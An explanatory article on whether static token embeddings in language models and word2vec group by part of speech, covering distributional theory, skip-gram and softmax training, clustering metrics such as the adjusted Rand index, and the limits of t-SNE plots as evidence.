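# Do static token embeddings cluster by part of speech, and what does that show about syntax?

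## What are token embeddings, parts of speech and syntax?

A token embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a language model stores for one item in its vocabulary. Researchers tend to find that nouns have vectors similar to those of other nouns, and verbs to those of other verbs. People often take this grouping by part of speech as a sign that the model has learned syntax, the rules for combining words into sentences. Whether that follows depends partly on what "grouping" means and partly on how much of syntax a word's part of speech can capture.

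### The embedding table

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the items of a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary list. The model uses that number to look up a row in its embedding table, whose values it learns in training. The table has one row for each token and one column for each dimension. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* gives 50,257 rows of 768 numbers for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That is about 38.6 million of the model's 124 million parameters. Recent tables are far larger. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 248,320 tokens and 2,560 dimensions for Qwen3.5-4B, or about 636 million numbers.

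Many tokens are whole words, but many are only pieces of words. Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly published models, share a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) counts 28,000 of these as full words or the beginnings of words. The rest are continuations of words. For example, a tokenizer might split a rare word such as "popsicle" into "pops" and "icle", and "icle" has no part of speech. Papadimitriou and Prince therefore used only tokens that match full words in their annotated word lists, so their results describe at most a little over half of the vocabulary.

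The row for a token is a static embedding: it is the same in every sentence. In Calvin University's demonstration sentence, "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her", both occurrences of "my" have the token number 616 and therefore the same 768 numbers. Their vectors become different only in later steps, which the textbook chapter *Transformers*, named after the design behind most current language models, describes. In a simple version, the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text, then passes the sum through a stack of layers that bring in information from the surrounding tokens. The output is a contextual representation, one vector for each occurrence. The word "book" has the same static embedding in "to book a flight" and "to read a book", but its contextual representations in the two phrases can differ.

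Static embeddings are older than large language models. Word2vec, a software package from 2013, learns one vector for each word in its vocabulary and has no layers that could adjust that vector to the sentence the word appears in. Much of the evidence on parts of speech comes from such vectors.

### Comparing two vectors

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

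cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The length |v| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of v. Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, illustrate cosine similarity with three-entry vectors that count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a word in Wikipedia. The vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2) and the vector for "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). Their dot product is 442 × 5 + 8 × 3982 + 2 × 3325 = 40,716. Their lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is 40,716 / (442 × 5,188), or 0.018. For "digital", with the vector (5, 1683, 1670), the cosine with "information" is 0.996. Dividing by length matters because frequent words have larger counts, so a raw dot product would make them seem similar to every word. The entries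 of a trained embedding don't have a plain meaning like "times near *pie*", but the cosine is calculated the same way.

### Input and output tables

A language model uses token vectors at its input and output. An input table turns each token into a vector. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with every row of an output table, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary.

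Some models, such as GPT-2, use a single table for both jobs. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) names Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the more recent small and medium models that do this. Larger models often keep two tables. In the Qwen3 family, models with up to 4 billion parameters use one table, and those with 8 billion or more use two.

When a model has separate input and output embedding tables, the two differ a good deal. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared the input and output vectors of the same tokens in a version of OLMo-1B with separate tables. The average cosine similarity was only 0.012, partly because two separate tables can lay out the same information along different axes. Fitting the best linear map from one table to the other raised it only to 0.574. Mapping the separate tables onto the shared table of another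 version of OLMo-1B gave 0.719 for the output table and 0.525 for the input table. A shared table is thus closer to an output table, and word classes that show up in it may reflect the job of predicting words more than the job of reading them.

### Parts of speech

A part of speech is a class of words that behave alike in grammar. Linguists classify words by their form, position and meaning. Differences in form are mostly in the endings. English nouns take a plural *-s* (goat, goats), and verbs change for tense and person (eat, eats, eating, eaten). Position is defined by the neighbouring words. For example, a noun can follow "a" or "this". If one word can replace another and the sentence stays grammatical, the two usually belong to the same class.

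Meaning is the least reliable guide to a word's part of speech, although schoolbooks rely on it when they define nouns as words for things and verbs as words for actions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, define the classes by neighbours and affixes and treat meaning only as a tendency. In one of their examples, "His pacing to and fro became quite annoying", the word "pacing" describes an action but follows "his" as a noun would. Affixes don't always identify the class either, since *-s* marks both plural nouns and third-person verbs, and "of" has no endings.

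Function words include prepositions such as "of", articles, conjunctions and pronouns. They are short and frequent, and languages seldom add new ones. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and most adverbs are content words, and speakers often coin new ones.

The number of parts of speech depends on the tagset, the list of labels a study uses. The Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English texts, has a tagset made for English, and Santorini (1990) set out the rules for using it in *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project*. Its usual version has 45 tags, of which Jurafsky and Martin list 36 as the core. *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset* (Petrov, Das and McDonald, 2011) maps the tags of existing collections onto 12 coarse classes meant to work across languages. Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates texts in many languages under one scheme, now has a fixed list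 of 17 tags, including separate ones for proper nouns and auxiliary verbs.

| Words | Universal tag | Penn Treebank tag |
|---|---|---|
| llama | NOUN | NN |
| llamas | NOUN | NNS |
| ate | VERB | VBD |
| eating | VERB | VBG |
| should | AUX | MD |
| by (preposition) | ADP | IN |
| whether | SCONJ | IN |

The Penn set divides nouns and verbs more finely than the Universal set, but its tag IN covers both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, which the Universal set separates. The choice of tagset can therefore change whether the same vectors appear to cluster by part of speech. For example, if past-tense verbs form their own cluster, it matches a Penn class exactly but contains only part of a Universal one.

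Some of the labels are also conventions. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the Korean word for "beautiful" behaves like a verb meaning "to be beautiful". Petrov, Das and McDonald nonetheless mapped such Korean verbs to the adjective tag. They say they took a pragmatic view and chose the categories they expected users of automatic taggers to need.

Another mismatch is that annotators tag each occurrence of a word, while a token has the same static embedding in every sentence. For example, both tagsets mark "Medicine" as a proper noun in "London Journal of Medicine", though it is a common noun in most sentences. Testing for clustering therefore requires deciding how to label words that annotators have tagged in more than one way.

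### Syntax as links between words

Syntax is about how words relate to each other, and one common way to write this down is as dependency relations. Each word in a sentence, except the root, has a labeled link to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", the verb "chased" is the root. "Dog" depends on "chased" as its subject, and "cat" depends on "chased" as its object. The first "the" depends on "dog" and the second on "cat", both as determiners.

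Universal Dependencies records the links between words separately from part-of-speech tags. For Slovene, CJVT's *Introduction to Tags* lists 17 parts of speech and 35 types of dependency relation.

In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" and "cat" are both nouns, but "dog" is the subject and "cat" is the object. Swapping them gives "The cat chased the dog", which has the same five words, hence the same static embeddings, and the same sequence of tags: determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun. The swap changes only the links between the words, and therefore who chased whom.

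A word's part of speech still limits the roles it can play. "The" cannot be the subject of "chased", and a reader who knows a word is a noun can expect a determiner or an adjective before it and a link to some verb. Jurafsky and Martin call parts of speech useful clues to sentence structure.

### Three meanings of "cluster"

"Embeddings cluster by part of speech" can mean that an unsupervised algorithm can recover the parts of speech from the vectors. The algorithm sorts the vectors by similarity into, say, 17 groups without using any part-of-speech tags, and the groups match the nouns, the verbs and the other classes.

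Saying that embeddings cluster by part of speech can also mean that, on average, two words of the same class are closer together than two words of different classes. To test this, Papadimitriou and Prince gave each pair of words a distance of 0 if they shared a part of speech and 1 if they didn't, then measured how well these values correlate with the distances between the words in the embedding table. They did not expect a high correlation, which would have meant that the embeddings encode little besides part of speech.

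The claim can also be about separability, meaning that a trained classifier can tell the classes apart. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Iyyer (2024), in *Probing / interpretability*, defines a probe as a small classifier trained on a model's vectors, without changing the model, to predict a linguistic property such as part of speech. Unlike a clustering algorithm, a probe is given the correct tags for some words and has to predict the tags of others. Zhou (2026), in *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models*, treats it as known that probes can read part of speech from language models' hidden representations, which are the vectors inside the layers. Static embeddings have to be tested separately.

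An invented example shows that some of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose each vector has two entries. The first is 0 for words about medicine and 10 for words about cooking, and the second is 0 for nouns and 1 for verbs. With fifty words of each kind, the vectors form four piles: medical nouns at (0, 0), medical verbs at (0, 1), cooking nouns at (10, 0) and cooking verbs at (10, 1). A probe can separate nouns from verbs without error because it can learn to ignore the first entry. Average closeness also holds, but only barely, since two words of the same class are about 5.1 apart on average and a noun and a verb are about 5.5 apart. Recovery fails completely, because the gap between the topics is ten times as wide as the gap between the classes, so an algorithm that looks for two groups will put "surgeon" with "diagnose" and "chef" with "bake".

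Average closeness can also hold without separability. If function words form a few tight bunches while nouns and verbs are thoroughly mixed, the bunches alone can lower the average distance within classes, even though no probe can separate the nouns from the verbs. Recovery is the strictest of the three. If the groups match the classes, a word's group predicts its part of speech, so a classifier can also separate the classes.

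## Why would training give words of the same part of speech similar vectors?

Word2vec and language models learn from text without part-of-speech labels. If nouns end up with similar vectors, the reason must be where they appear in the text. Linguists had an argument for why this might happen long before embeddings existed.

### The distributional argument

In the 1950s the American linguist Zellig Harris proposed grouping the elements of a language into categories by the positions they occupy. As Lenci and Sahlgren explain in *Distributional Semantics*, Harris defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs. An environment is the set of elements around the given element in an utterance. A linguist can then put elements with matching distributions into one class without considering their meaning.

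In *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* (2024), Mickus illustrates the procedure with the sentence "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM". In a large collection of texts, only the days of the week are likely to fill the gap. If the days can also replace each other everywhere else, they form a substitution set, and a linguist can then treat "this Wednesday" and "this Sunday" as the same context. "The university is closed this Wednesday" and "The library is closed this Sunday" now differ only in "university" and "library", so those two words can start another set.

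Harris also linked distribution to meaning, writing in his 1954 paper *Distributional Structure* that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" have almost the same environments, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. Later researchers turned this into the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. Similar contexts are thus supposed to reveal both grammatical class and meaning, and the argument doesn't distinguish between the two.

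### A four-word example

To turn the argument into vectors, count how often each word occurs in each context. The counts below are invented.

| Word | after "the" | after "will" | before "is" | before "quickly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| cat | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| run | 2 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| sleep | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. For "dog" and "cat", the dot product is 8 × 6 + 6 × 5 = 78 and the lengths are 10 and 7.81, so the cosine is about 0.999. "Run" and "sleep" have a cosine of 0.995, although both are sometimes used as nouns ("the run"). The cosine for "dog" and "run" is only 0.25. A clustering algorithm set to form two groups would separate the nouns from the verbs.

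These four contexts all depend on grammar, but we can add two that depend on topic: a sentence that mentions a park, and one that mentions a bed. Suppose "dog" and "run" each occur ten times with "park" and once with "bed", while "cat" and "sleep" each occur once with "park" and ten times with "bed".

| Pair | Cosine, four grammatical contexts | Cosine, with the two topical contexts |
|---|---|---|
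| dog, cat | 0.999 | 0.54 |
| run, sleep | 0.995 | 0.51 |
| dog, run | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| cat, sleep | 0.19 | 0.71 |

"Dog" is now closer to "run" than to "cat", and the words fall naturally into two groups, outdoor words and bedroom words. As with the medical and cooking words earlier, a probe could still separate the nouns from the verbs.

### Early experiments

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave one of the first demonstrations with a neural network. He wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. The network read the sentences one word at a time and learned to predict the next word. Each word was encoded as 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the encoding did not show that "dog" was more like "cat" than like "smash". A hidden layer of 150 units combined the current word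 with a copy of the layer's own previous state, which gave the network a memory of earlier words.

After training, Elman averaged the hidden-layer vectors for all occurrences of each word and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree split first into nouns and verbs. Verbs then divided by whether they took an object, and nouns into animate and inanimate, with further branches for people, animals, food and breakable things. Elman had put these distinctions into the sentences through templates, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun, and the network recovered them from word order alone.

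These averages also reflect the preceding words, so they are not static embeddings. Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could create the groups by itself, because words of one class follow similar words and their averages would be similar even without learning. Elman therefore clustered all of the roughly 27,000 occurrences separately and got the same tree, with every occurrence in its own word's branch. But another of his tests suggests how much the context contributed. He replaced "man" throughout with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network with no further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree.

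*Class-based n-gram models of natural language* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) introduced a method, now known as Brown clustering, that sorts words into classes so that the class of one word is as informative as possible about the class of the next. In its basic form, the method starts with every word in its own class and repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger loses the least of this information. It uses no neural network, only counts of adjacent word pairs in real text.

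Brown and colleagues used a version of this method to divide 260,741 words into 1,000 classes, based on about 366 million words of text. One class contained the days of the week, another "down", "backwards", "ashore" and "sideways", and another "had", "hadn't", "would've" and "could've". The misspellings "tha" and "theat" were in the same class as "that". Most of the classes they printed contain words of a single part of speech, but only a small subset of those words. For example, "water", "gas" and "coal" are in a different noun class from "mother", "wife" and "father". Brown and colleagues chose these classes because they found them interesting. A random sample was messier and included a class with "industry", "producers", "fishery" and "Arabia".

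In *Distributional Part-of-Speech Tagging* (1995), Schütze measured how well such groups match parts of speech. For each of the 47,025 different words in the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, he counted how often each of the 250 most frequent words came directly before and directly after it. He then reduced each word's 500 counts to 50 numbers with singular value decomposition, which keeps the main patterns of variation in a table and drops the minor ones.

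The compression matters because similar words can have very different raw counts. "A" comes before consonant sounds and "an" before vowel sounds, so they share no right-hand neighbours and their right-hand counts have a cosine of 0. Compression brings the two together because the difference between them affects few other words. Trained embeddings also have to compress, since they have only hundreds of dimensions for tens of thousands of words.

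Schütze sorted the 47,025 vectors into 200 clusters and matched the clusters to 16 grammatical tags. He scored each tag from 0 to 1 with the F measure, which combines the share of the tag's occurrences that were labelled correctly with the share of the tag's labels that were correct. The average was 0.49, with determiners at 0.87, nouns at 0.77 and "-ing" forms at only 0.24. The "to" of "to eat" scored 0 because every "to" in the corpus had to go into the same cluster, including the prepositions. When Schütze also used the neighbouring words to classify each occurrence separately, the average rose to 0.72 and the "to" of "to eat" reached 0.96.

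The lower figure is the relevant one for static embeddings because it comes from one vector per word. Even that figure is generous as a measure of how well parts of speech can be recovered without labels, because nouns alone took up 98 of the 200 clusters. The test would have been much harder with 16 clusters instead of 200.

### Narrow and wide contexts

The width of the context should affect whether the vectors reflect part of speech or topic more strongly. A word's part of speech restricts its immediate neighbours. That restriction no longer applies fifty words away, but the topic is often still the same. For example, "the" directly before a word is strong evidence of a noun phrase. Its presence somewhere in a stretch of a thousand English words is almost no evidence about the word at the centre, because such a stretch contains "the" dozens of times whatever that word is.

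Brown and colleagues tried both widths. For a second set of classes, they counted words that occurred together within a window of 1,001 words, leaving out the five at the centre. One class included "attorney", "counsel", "trial", "court" and "judge". Another contained "write", "writes", "writing", "written", "wrote" and "pen", which mixes verbs with a noun. The clustering procedure was similar to the earlier one, so the classes changed from grammatical to topical mainly because the researchers counted different things.

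Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language*, varied the width of the context gradually. They trained a network on Wikipedia articles to take a single word and predict which words would follow it, with nearer words counting for more. The very next word carried 80% of the weight at the narrowest setting and 20% at the widest. They then clustered the network's predictions for 600 frequent nouns, verbs and adjectives. With three clusters at the narrowest setting, the adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the parts of speech was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The index fell steadily as the context widened.

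The result fits the argument, but the clustered vectors were the network's predictions, not the rows of its embedding table. The researchers had also replaced rare words in the training text with placeholders, such as one for unknown nouns and one for unknown verbs, which gave the network some part-of-speech information. Neither point obviously explains why longer horizons did worse. Training word2vec with different window sizes is a more direct test for static embeddings.

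Even a narrow window captures some meaning. "The dog barked" and "the dog slept" put "dog" directly before verbs that suit animals, and Elman's tree separated food from people using sentences of at most three words. Narrow windows should therefore cluster nouns apart from verbs and, among the nouns, animals apart from tools.

### What skip-gram learns

Training embeddings with skip-gram, a popular word2vec method, is closely related to counting neighbours. Skip-gram pairs each word in a text with every word inside a window around it, say five positions to either side. Each vocabulary item has two vectors, w for its role as the central word and c for its role as context. In the version with negative sampling, training raises the dot product w · c for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for made-up pairs, which the program creates by drawing k random contexts for each real pair.

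Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this training aims at. Write #(w, c) for the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) for the totals of each member, and |D| for the number of pairs overall. The program produces the same pair as a random one about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times. With x for w · c and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the part of the training goal that concerns this pair is

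#(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| × log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best value:

w · c = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the word and the context. It compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were independent. In the four-word table, which has 52 counts, "dog" occurs 14 times, the context after "the" occurs 17 times, and the two occur together 8 times. Their PMI is log(8 × 52 / (14 × 17)), or 0.56. The PMI with the same context is 0.51 for "cat", −0.90 for "run" and −1.37 for "sleep". So skip-gram compresses a large table of co-occurrence statistics into two smaller tables of vectors, without building the large one.

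If two words had the same PMI with every context, their vectors would need the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors point in enough different directions, the two word vectors must then be identical. But real words have only similar PMI values, and real embeddings have far too few dimensions to match every value. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) notes that the original proof assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts, though later work relaxes this. With fewer dimensions, training can't eliminate every error, and it gives the most weight to errors on frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg said they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar words similar vectors. There are good reasons to expect this tendency, but experiments have to show how strong it is.

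Levy and Goldberg point out that the contexts a word rarely appears in also matter for grammar, since all verbs share a strong tendency not to follow determiners. Researchers who work with PMI tables often replace all negative values with zero, because those contexts seem to reveal little about a word's meaning, but doing so would discard part of what verbs have in common.

Standard skip-gram loses some evidence about part of speech because it ignores whether a neighbour comes before or after the word. In "chase the dog", "the" comes after the verb and before the noun, but skip-gram counts it simply as a neighbour of both. Schütze had kept left and right neighbours separate for this sort of reason.

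### How a language model updates its output table

A language model trains on a similar signal. Write h for the context vector, the final vector that the layers compute from the preceding text, and uᵢ for the output embedding of token i. A function called softmax turns the scores uᵢ · h into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −log pₜ, where t is the token that actually comes next. Written out, this is −uₜ · h + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h). Differentiating with respect to uᵢ gives

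gradient for uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) × h

where yᵢ is 1 if token i is the one that comes next and 0 otherwise. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this gradient. If "dog" comes next and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, its vector moves towards h in proportion to 0.95. If "cat" had a probability of 0.04, its vector moves away from h in proportion to 0.04.

Over many sentences, training moves the vectors for "dog" and "cat" closer together because both words appear in the same contexts, even though each occurrence of one pushes the other's vector away from that context's vector. Suppose a model with 50,000 tokens starts by giving each the same probability, and is trained on 1,000 occurrences each of the contexts "the" and "will", with the next-word counts from the table. If the probabilities and context vectors stay fixed, the updates to "dog" add up to 7.98 times the vector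 for "the" minus 0.02 times the vector for "will". The corresponding coefficients are 5.98 and −0.02 for "cat", 1.98 and 6.98 for "run", and 0.98 and 5.98 for "sleep". If the two context vectors are of equal length and at right angles, the total updates for "dog" and "cat" point in almost exactly the same direction. Those for "run" and "sleep" have a cosine of 0.99, and those for "dog" and "run" have a cosine of 0.27.

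In real training, the probabilities and context vectors change constantly, but tokens that fit the same contexts still receive similar updates. Mickus relates this to structural linguistics, saying that a language model spreads its probability over the words that compete for one position, much as Harris collected words that could replace each other. Probability makes membership a matter of degree, whereas Harris's sets have definite members.

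### Input tables and shared tables

A token's input embedding affects predictions only after the token has appeared in the text, so the training signal for the input embedding of "dog" comes from the words that follow "dog". That signal passes back through all the layers, so no formula as short as the one above describes it. Roughly, two tokens should get similar input embeddings if swapping one for the other makes little difference to what comes next. In the four-word table, the contexts before "is" and before "quickly" affect the input embeddings, and those after "the" and after "will" affect the output embeddings.

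Tokens may group differently by the words that follow them than by the words that precede them. When Schütze compared words by what came before them, those closest to "onto" included "into", "toward" and "away". When he compared them by what came after, the closest included "reduce" and "among", because transitive verbs and prepositions both come before noun phrases. The network of Immertreu and colleagues, which predicts only following words, shows similar mixtures when the test covers 13 parts of speech instead of three. One cluster combined prepositions with past participles, and another combined "that" and "because" with "said" and "believed", all words that often come right before a clause. A language model's layers also use earlier words, so its input table need not show the same mixtures, but there is reason to expect some.

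The two tables also change at different speeds during training. Each prediction changes every row of the output table, at least slightly, but a row of the input table gets a training signal only when its token appears in the text. Lopardo and colleagues tracked both tables in the version of OLMo-1B that keeps them separate. After 20,000 training steps, the average cosine between a token's current vector and its random starting vector was about 0.56 in the output table and 0.87 in the input table. An input table can therefore stay close to its random start for longer, which limits how much its vectors can group.

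A shared table adds the two kinds of update together. When Lopardo and colleagues trained OLMo-1B with one table, the output side supplied about 70% of the signal during the first 1,000 steps. Multiplying the input side by five for 10,000 steps reduced the table's similarity to a separate output table, as expected, but only from 0.384 to 0.369. They ran each setting once, so that small change is weak evidence. *AF-Muon* (2026) tested each signal alone in another small model with a shared table. The model learned far more slowly with only input-side updates to the table than with only output-side updates, and it did best with both. This imbalance would explain why a shared table resembles a separate output table more than an input table.

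### Local co-occurrence is enough

None of this requires any representation of sentence structure. If we cut a large text into pairs of adjacent words and shuffled the pairs, no sentence would remain and nothing would record which noun was the subject of which verb. Brown clustering would still produce the same classes, because it uses only the pair counts. Schütze's word vectors would not change either.

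A language model can use more information, since its context vector can draw on everything earlier in the text. For example, in "the keys to the cabinet ___", a model that has identified "keys" as the subject can favour "are" over "is", and that preference will affect the updates for both tokens. Sentence structure can therefore refine the embeddings of a model that tracks it, but the embeddings would still divide broadly into nouns and verbs if the model didn't track structure.

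Adjacent words are sometimes not enough to determine a word's part of speech. Schütze found that his method confused the adverb "currently" in "Hester, currently Dean of" with the conjunction "if" in "to add that, if United States policies", because each has a comma on its left and a noun phrase on its right. Telling them apart requires looking at words further away.

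## How is clustering tested, and what do word2vec vectors show?

To measure how strongly word vectors group by part of speech, researchers cluster the vectors and compare the clusters with the words' tags.

### K-means

The usual algorithm is k-means. The researcher picks the number of groups, k, and a program then follows four steps:

1. Choose k starting centres, for example the vectors of k random words.
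2. Put each word in the group of its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the words in its group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no word changes group.

No round can increase the sum of the squared distances between the words and their centres, so the procedure always stops. The result depends on the starting centres. In the earlier example of invented medical and cooking words, there are fifty words at each of (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1). If k is 2 and the starting centres are a medical noun and a cooking noun, the words divide by topic. The centres move to (0, 0.5) and (10, 0.5), each word is 0.5 from its centre, and the squared distances add up to 200 × 0.25 = 50.

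If the procedure instead starts from a medical noun and a medical verb, every noun, including the cooking nouns, is nearer to the starting noun, and every verb is nearer to the starting verb. The centres move to (5, 0) and (5, 1), and the procedure stops with the nouns and verbs perfectly separated. But each word is now 5 from its centre, so the squared distances add up to 5,000.

Researchers usually run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the smallest sum. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026), for example, uses ten starts to sort 68 words into six groups by meaning. With the medical and cooking words, keeping the smallest sum would discard the grammatical division and keep the topical one, because k-means finds compact groups and does not favour grammatical differences over others.

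### Scoring the groups

Suppose k-means sorts six nouns and four verbs into two clusters. Cluster A has five nouns and one verb, and cluster B has one noun and three verbs.

Many-to-one accuracy is the share of words whose tag matches the most common tag in their cluster. The most common tag is noun in cluster A and verb in cluster B, and eight of the ten words match, so the score is 0.80. It is called many-to-one because many clusters can share one tag. Much of the score doesn't depend on separating the parts of speech, since a single cluster with all ten words would get 0.60.

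The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of words, of which ten words make 45. Clusters and tags agree on a pair if both put the two words together or both keep them apart. In the example, 13 pairs are together in both (ten pairs of nouns in A and three pairs of verbs in B) and 16 are apart in both. The plain Rand index is therefore 29/45, or 0.644. If we shuffled the words at random between clusters of the same sizes, the average would be 0.502. The adjusted index measures how far the clustering gets from that level towards perfect agreement:

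ARI = (0.644 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.29

V-measure uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. When a word's cluster is unknown, the uncertainty about whether it is a noun or a verb is 0.971 bits. Knowing the cluster reduces this to 0.715 bits on average. Homogeneity is the share of uncertainty removed, 1 − 0.715/0.971 = 0.26. Completeness is the share of uncertainty about a word's cluster that is removed by knowing its tag, which here is also 0.26. V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness.

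| Clusters for the ten words | Many-to-one | V-measure | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster with all ten | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| A (5 nouns, 1 verb) and B (1 noun, 3 verbs) | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 3 nouns, 3 nouns, 4 verbs | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ten clusters of one word | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 |

The last row shows why the number of clusters matters. Ten one-word clusters group nothing, but they have perfect many-to-one accuracy and a higher V-measure than A and B. Only the adjusted Rand index falls to 0. A middling adjusted Rand index can come from clusters that mix tags or from clusters that each contain only part of one tag's words. In the third row, no cluster mixes nouns with verbs, but the score is only 0.59 because the nouns are split into two clusters, perhaps one for people and one for food.

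The same thing happens with real vectors. In *A Grounded Unsupervised Universal Part-of-Speech Tagger for Low-Resource Languages* (2019), Cardenas, Lin and colleagues first tried 17 clusters, one for each Universal Dependencies tag, but each cluster contained words with various tags. The clusters became purer as the number rose, and they settled on 500. One-to-one accuracy, a stricter score that matches each tag to only one cluster, tends to fall as clusters are added, while many-to-one accuracy tends to rise (*Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition*, 2023). *Modelling the Lexicon in Unsupervised Part of Speech Induction* (2014) cites evidence that V-measure is less sensitive to the number of clusters than many-to-one accuracy, an advantage that disappears when every method uses the same number. Many studies therefore set the number of clusters to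 the number of tags.

### Why plots are weak evidence

Papers and blog posts often illustrate clustering with a two-dimensional plot in which each dot is a word and each colour a part of speech. The plot has to squeeze hundreds of dimensions into two, usually with a method called t-SNE or a similar one called UMAP. For each word i, t-SNE turns the distances to the other words into shares that add up to 1:

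share of word j = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two words, and σᵢ controls the size of word i's neighbourhood. The program computes similar shares for the dots on the page and moves the dots until the two sets of shares match as closely as possible.

The formula discards some information about distance. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), a factor that cancels out. Suppose nouns are at a distance of 1 from each other and 2 from verbs, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20. Nouns are then hardly closer to each other than to verbs, but t-SNE can produce the same plot.

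In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this property to prove that any clearly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with barely separated clusters. Their proof allows the data almost as many dimensions as points, whereas 10,000 word vectors have only a few hundred dimensions, so it doesn't show that every clearly clustered plot of word vectors could come from such data. t-SNE can also hide real clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of two well-separated clouds, the clusters vanished from the plot. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) warns that both t-SNE and UMAP can create spurious clusters.

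Plots are still useful for finding things to test. Bergam and colleagues discuss earlier proofs that t-SNE displays clusters if they are separated well enough. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of such methods, recommends using plots to form hypotheses and then checking them by other means. It advises against running a clustering algorithm on the two-dimensional coordinates, and warns that the gaps between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots don't indicate distances in the original space. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers to find out how common misuse is, and reports that people frequently read the gaps as distances. Colour can also mislead, because a region of blue dots beside a region of red ones looks like two clusters even if there is no gap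 between them.

*Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) uses both a t-SNE plot of Polish word vectors and a trained classifier. Verbs and participles form clear groups in the plot, and the classifier identifies them with more than 98% accuracy. Nouns, adjectives and gerunds overlap in the plot. The classifier also confuses these categories (for example, it labels 61 gerunds as nouns), which makes the overlap in the plot more credible.

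### Clustering and classifying the same vectors

The distinction between recovery and separability is clearest in *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models*, where Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2016) tested both on the same word2vec vectors. They used the British National Corpus, about 98 million words of English with automatically assigned part-of-speech tags. They replaced every word with its dictionary form (lemma) and attached its tag, so the noun and the verb "love" became separate items, "love_NOUN" and "love_VERB". They then trained 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors with a window of two words on either side, and took the vectors of the 10,000 most frequent items.

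K-means with 16 groups, one for each tag, gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.52. Kutuzov and colleagues call this very poor and explain that the words tend to group by meaning. The score is still far above chance, so the groups follow part of speech to a considerable extent. Some of the shortfall may also come from k-means splitting a large class, such as nouns, into clean groups by topic. But with only 16 groups, each extra noun group forces smaller classes to share a group.

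They next trained a logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the vector's 300 entries for each tag and picks the tag with the highest result. Its accuracy was 0.98 in tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every tenth has been tested. On about 17,000 rarer words that were not in its training data, its F-score was 0.91. As with the medical and cooking words, a classifier can learn to ignore topic, unlike k-means.

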